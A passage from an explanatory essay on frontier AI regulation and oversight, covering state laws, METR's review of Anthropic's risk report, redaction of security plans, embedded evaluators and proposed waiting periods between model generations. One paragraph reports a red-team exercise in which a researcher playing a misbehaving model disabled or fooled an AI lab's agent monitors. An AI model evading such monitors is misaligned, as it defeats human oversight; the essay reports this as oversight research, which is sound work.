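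This approach gives companies a reason to leave completion dates out of their legally required frameworks, since they could face a penalty for missing them. Companies can also keep their more ambitious plans in other documents. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law. California probably could not fine the company for breaking a promise made only there.

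The law prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, even when those claims appear outside the framework. A lab could violate this rule by knowingly reporting an unfinished safeguard as complete, but probably not by openly postponing it.

California could still ask for more. Singer and colleagues say that one thing the state must decide as it puts the law into practice is how detailed frameworks should be. They also think the state will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Requiring a date for each planned safeguard would help with both, although companies might respond by planning fewer safeguards.

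New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Paypers reports that they will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Incident reports show when a safeguard was missing or failed, so they can help outsiders measure how far safeguards actually lagged behind capabilities, but they arrive too late to correct a gap in the lab's schedule.

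Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, at least a year after Anthropic's earliest date for automated R&D and perhaps after OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated researcher. If auditors compare each company with its own framework, they can check only the deadlines it contains. Even without deadlines, they could record which safeguards were working each year, which would let outsiders date a safeguard's completion to within a year.

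### What METR could see

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "very low". METR's examination of that section is a good example of what an outside reviewer can find. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the unpublished material it received, which included:

- the questions in a staff survey about the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, and summaries of follow-up conversations;
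- some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress;
- Anthropic's internal review of its own report.

METR also drew on its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. For that review, METR (2026) read an unredacted version, including five passages that Anthropic removed before publication, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic's main evidence was the survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance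 was very low.

Anthropic contacted only the five people whose initial answers were more worrying, to clarify what they meant. METR thought such conversations could push people towards reassuring answers, although it saw no reason in the summaries to expect strong pressure in this case. The survey's wording might have had a similar effect, since one table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

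Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, and a reader of the public report could not have discovered it.

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research, but AI progress could accelerate dramatically before a model could do that. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering and run and analyse every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

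METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. An assessment made before release can't draw on months of public use, so Anthropic will have to provide better evidence if the next one is to come in time.

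### What changed after the review

METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. One covered Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and making clear that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR removed one significant criticism and one minor one from the second version, but its overall finding stayed the same.

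METR had also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. Anthropic's April survey on Mythos Preview had only two more participants than the one METR criticised. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but less confidently than before, according to ai.rud.is.

METR's role has grown since it criticised a company's survey. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The next month, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure matters for the forecast and is close to the doubling that forms part of Anthropic's early warning for automated R&D.

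The spring review had two limits. First, Anthropic could veto its publication, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way and in the end removed nothing from the review. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review. Second, METR assessed whether a dangerous ability had arrived, but not whether the matching security would be ready when it did.

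### Security plans and redaction

Security plans are the part of a schedule that a lab is least likely to publish. A list of missing protections, with a completion date for each, would show a thief where to attack and how long each weakness will last. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, as well as trade secrets, public safety and national security. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic redacted even the title of the appendix just before the one on protecting model weights.

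In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends that companies redact only what they need to and explain what kind of information they removed. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. Readers of the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach with all the company's information.

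These proposals would make redactions harder to abuse. But Anthropic would have companies describe their security only "at a general level" in public and give the details to a government agency on request. Its recommendations would not require developers to give a capability forecast or a completion date for a safeguard, although Anthropic publishes both itself.

Some dates are safe to publish because they reveal much less than a design does. A thief would learn very little about Anthropic's remaining weaknesses from its July 2027 deadline for hardening the company. If a date is too sensitive to publish, a reviewer could see it in private and publish only how the safeguard schedule compares with the capability forecast. For example, if a lab's confidential forecast put automated research in March 2030 and its plans put SL4 security in September 2030, the reviewer could report that the security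 plan is "between three and nine months late" without revealing either date or any technical detail.

METR has already published a similar statement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the information the companies redacted contained nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, rather than each company's, about whether the redactions matter.

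### Trustees and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports without waiting for a new law. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. METR did review the section on automated R&D, but a review requested by the trust could also cover the security plans.

Another remedy is to put evaluators inside the company. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A current model would find this much harder, because monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost at once. A reviewer who only read documents would have had little chance of finding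 the weakness.

In September, Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and by November it had begun working with them, according to Amodei. An embedded evaluator might notice engineers leaving a security project weeks before the company announced a delay. But to hold the company to its schedule, the evaluator would need to see the security plans and be free to report that the work was late. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* says that evaluators should protect confidential information but generally face no other limits on what they publish. These terms are much better than the ones METR had in the spring.

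Companies may also look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests that governments rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to companies at random. It also describes an agency that could fine a company or stop it from deploying more models. The agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. These grounds do not include a company being late to secure a model that is still in training.

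### A wait of 60 to 90 days

A government could also slow AI development so that safeguards have time to catch up. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

Under the proposal in his November essay, a company that develops a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may extend it.

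The next table compares these waits with the lead times of several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Share covered by 14 days | Share covered by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a new jailbreak | 1 to 10 days | All | All |
| OpenAI's offline training environment | About 11 weeks | 18% | All |
| Anthropic's check on where outputs come from | 6 months | 8% | 49% |
| Hardening a whole company | 14 months or more | 3% or less | 21% or less |
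| Secure data centre | 2 to 5 years | 1% to 2% | 5% to 12% |

A 90-day wait is therefore long enough to finish a nearly complete safeguard or extend an existing one to everywhere the model runs, but far too short to construct a secure building from scratch.

The wait is also short for an outside review. METR began its review of the February report on 6 March, sent Anthropic a first list of disagreements after 19 days, and published after 63 days. A 14-day wait would have ended before METR sent the list, and a 60-day wait would have ended three days before METR published. That review covered one section of one report, and METR was still trying out the process, so later reviews may be faster.

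The delay to AI progress would be shorter than the wait itself, because researchers can keep working with their older models. Suppose the next generation would take 120 days to build with the old model and 60 days with the new one. During a 90-day wait, the researchers would finish three quarters of the work at the old speed. The last quarter would take 15 days with the new model, for a total of 105 days. The wait would have delayed the next generation by 45 days. In general, if the next model takes longer than the wait to build at the old speed,

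delay = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up),

where the speed-up is how many times faster the work goes with the new model. For a model that doubles the pace, a 14-day wait causes a delay of only seven days.

The rule has more effect as models get better at research. If a model could build its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to about 26. This effect is closer to Amodei's aim, since he proposes the rule as a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving themselves out of control, and the wait doesn't have to be as long as a construction project to do that.

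As a way of scheduling safeguards, though, the rule has a serious flaw, because the wait ends after a fixed number of days whether or not the safeguards are ready. The agency could fix this by using its power to extend the wait until an evaluator confirmed that a named safeguard was working. Theft would still be a danger throughout the wait, because someone who stole the new model would not follow the rule.

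Extra time helps if a company uses it well. According to The Straits Times, postponing the training of its next model let Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the company became without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

### Who gains from the rules

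Critics of Amodei's plans object that a leading company is proposing rules for its own industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for customers and investors is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

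Established companies can more easily afford the evaluators, reports and lawyers that such rules require. They also have more influence over the standards their competitors must meet. Anthropic's June proposals would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would exempt most small companies. But a challenger would have to start paying for compliance just as it became large enough to compete.

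The waiting period is less likely to protect the leader. If it applies only to models well beyond the existing frontier, the leader has to wait while its rivals use their best models to catch up. A company with a three-month lead could lose much of it during a 90-day wait. So the objection is stronger against the reporting and evaluation duties than against the wait, unless the agency defines "significantly greater capabilities" broadly enough to cover the challengers' models too.

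Other critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. At 90 days each, they would add about 18 months, which might be enough to harden a company's security but not to build a secure data centre. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its rivals do, and he objects that Amodei will not adopt even the 90-day wait alone.

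Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. It also suggests that a wait long enough to finish most safeguards would have to bind all the leading companies at once. Having an independent agency set the length would partly answer Karpf's objection, because Amodei would no longer decide how long his own company waits.
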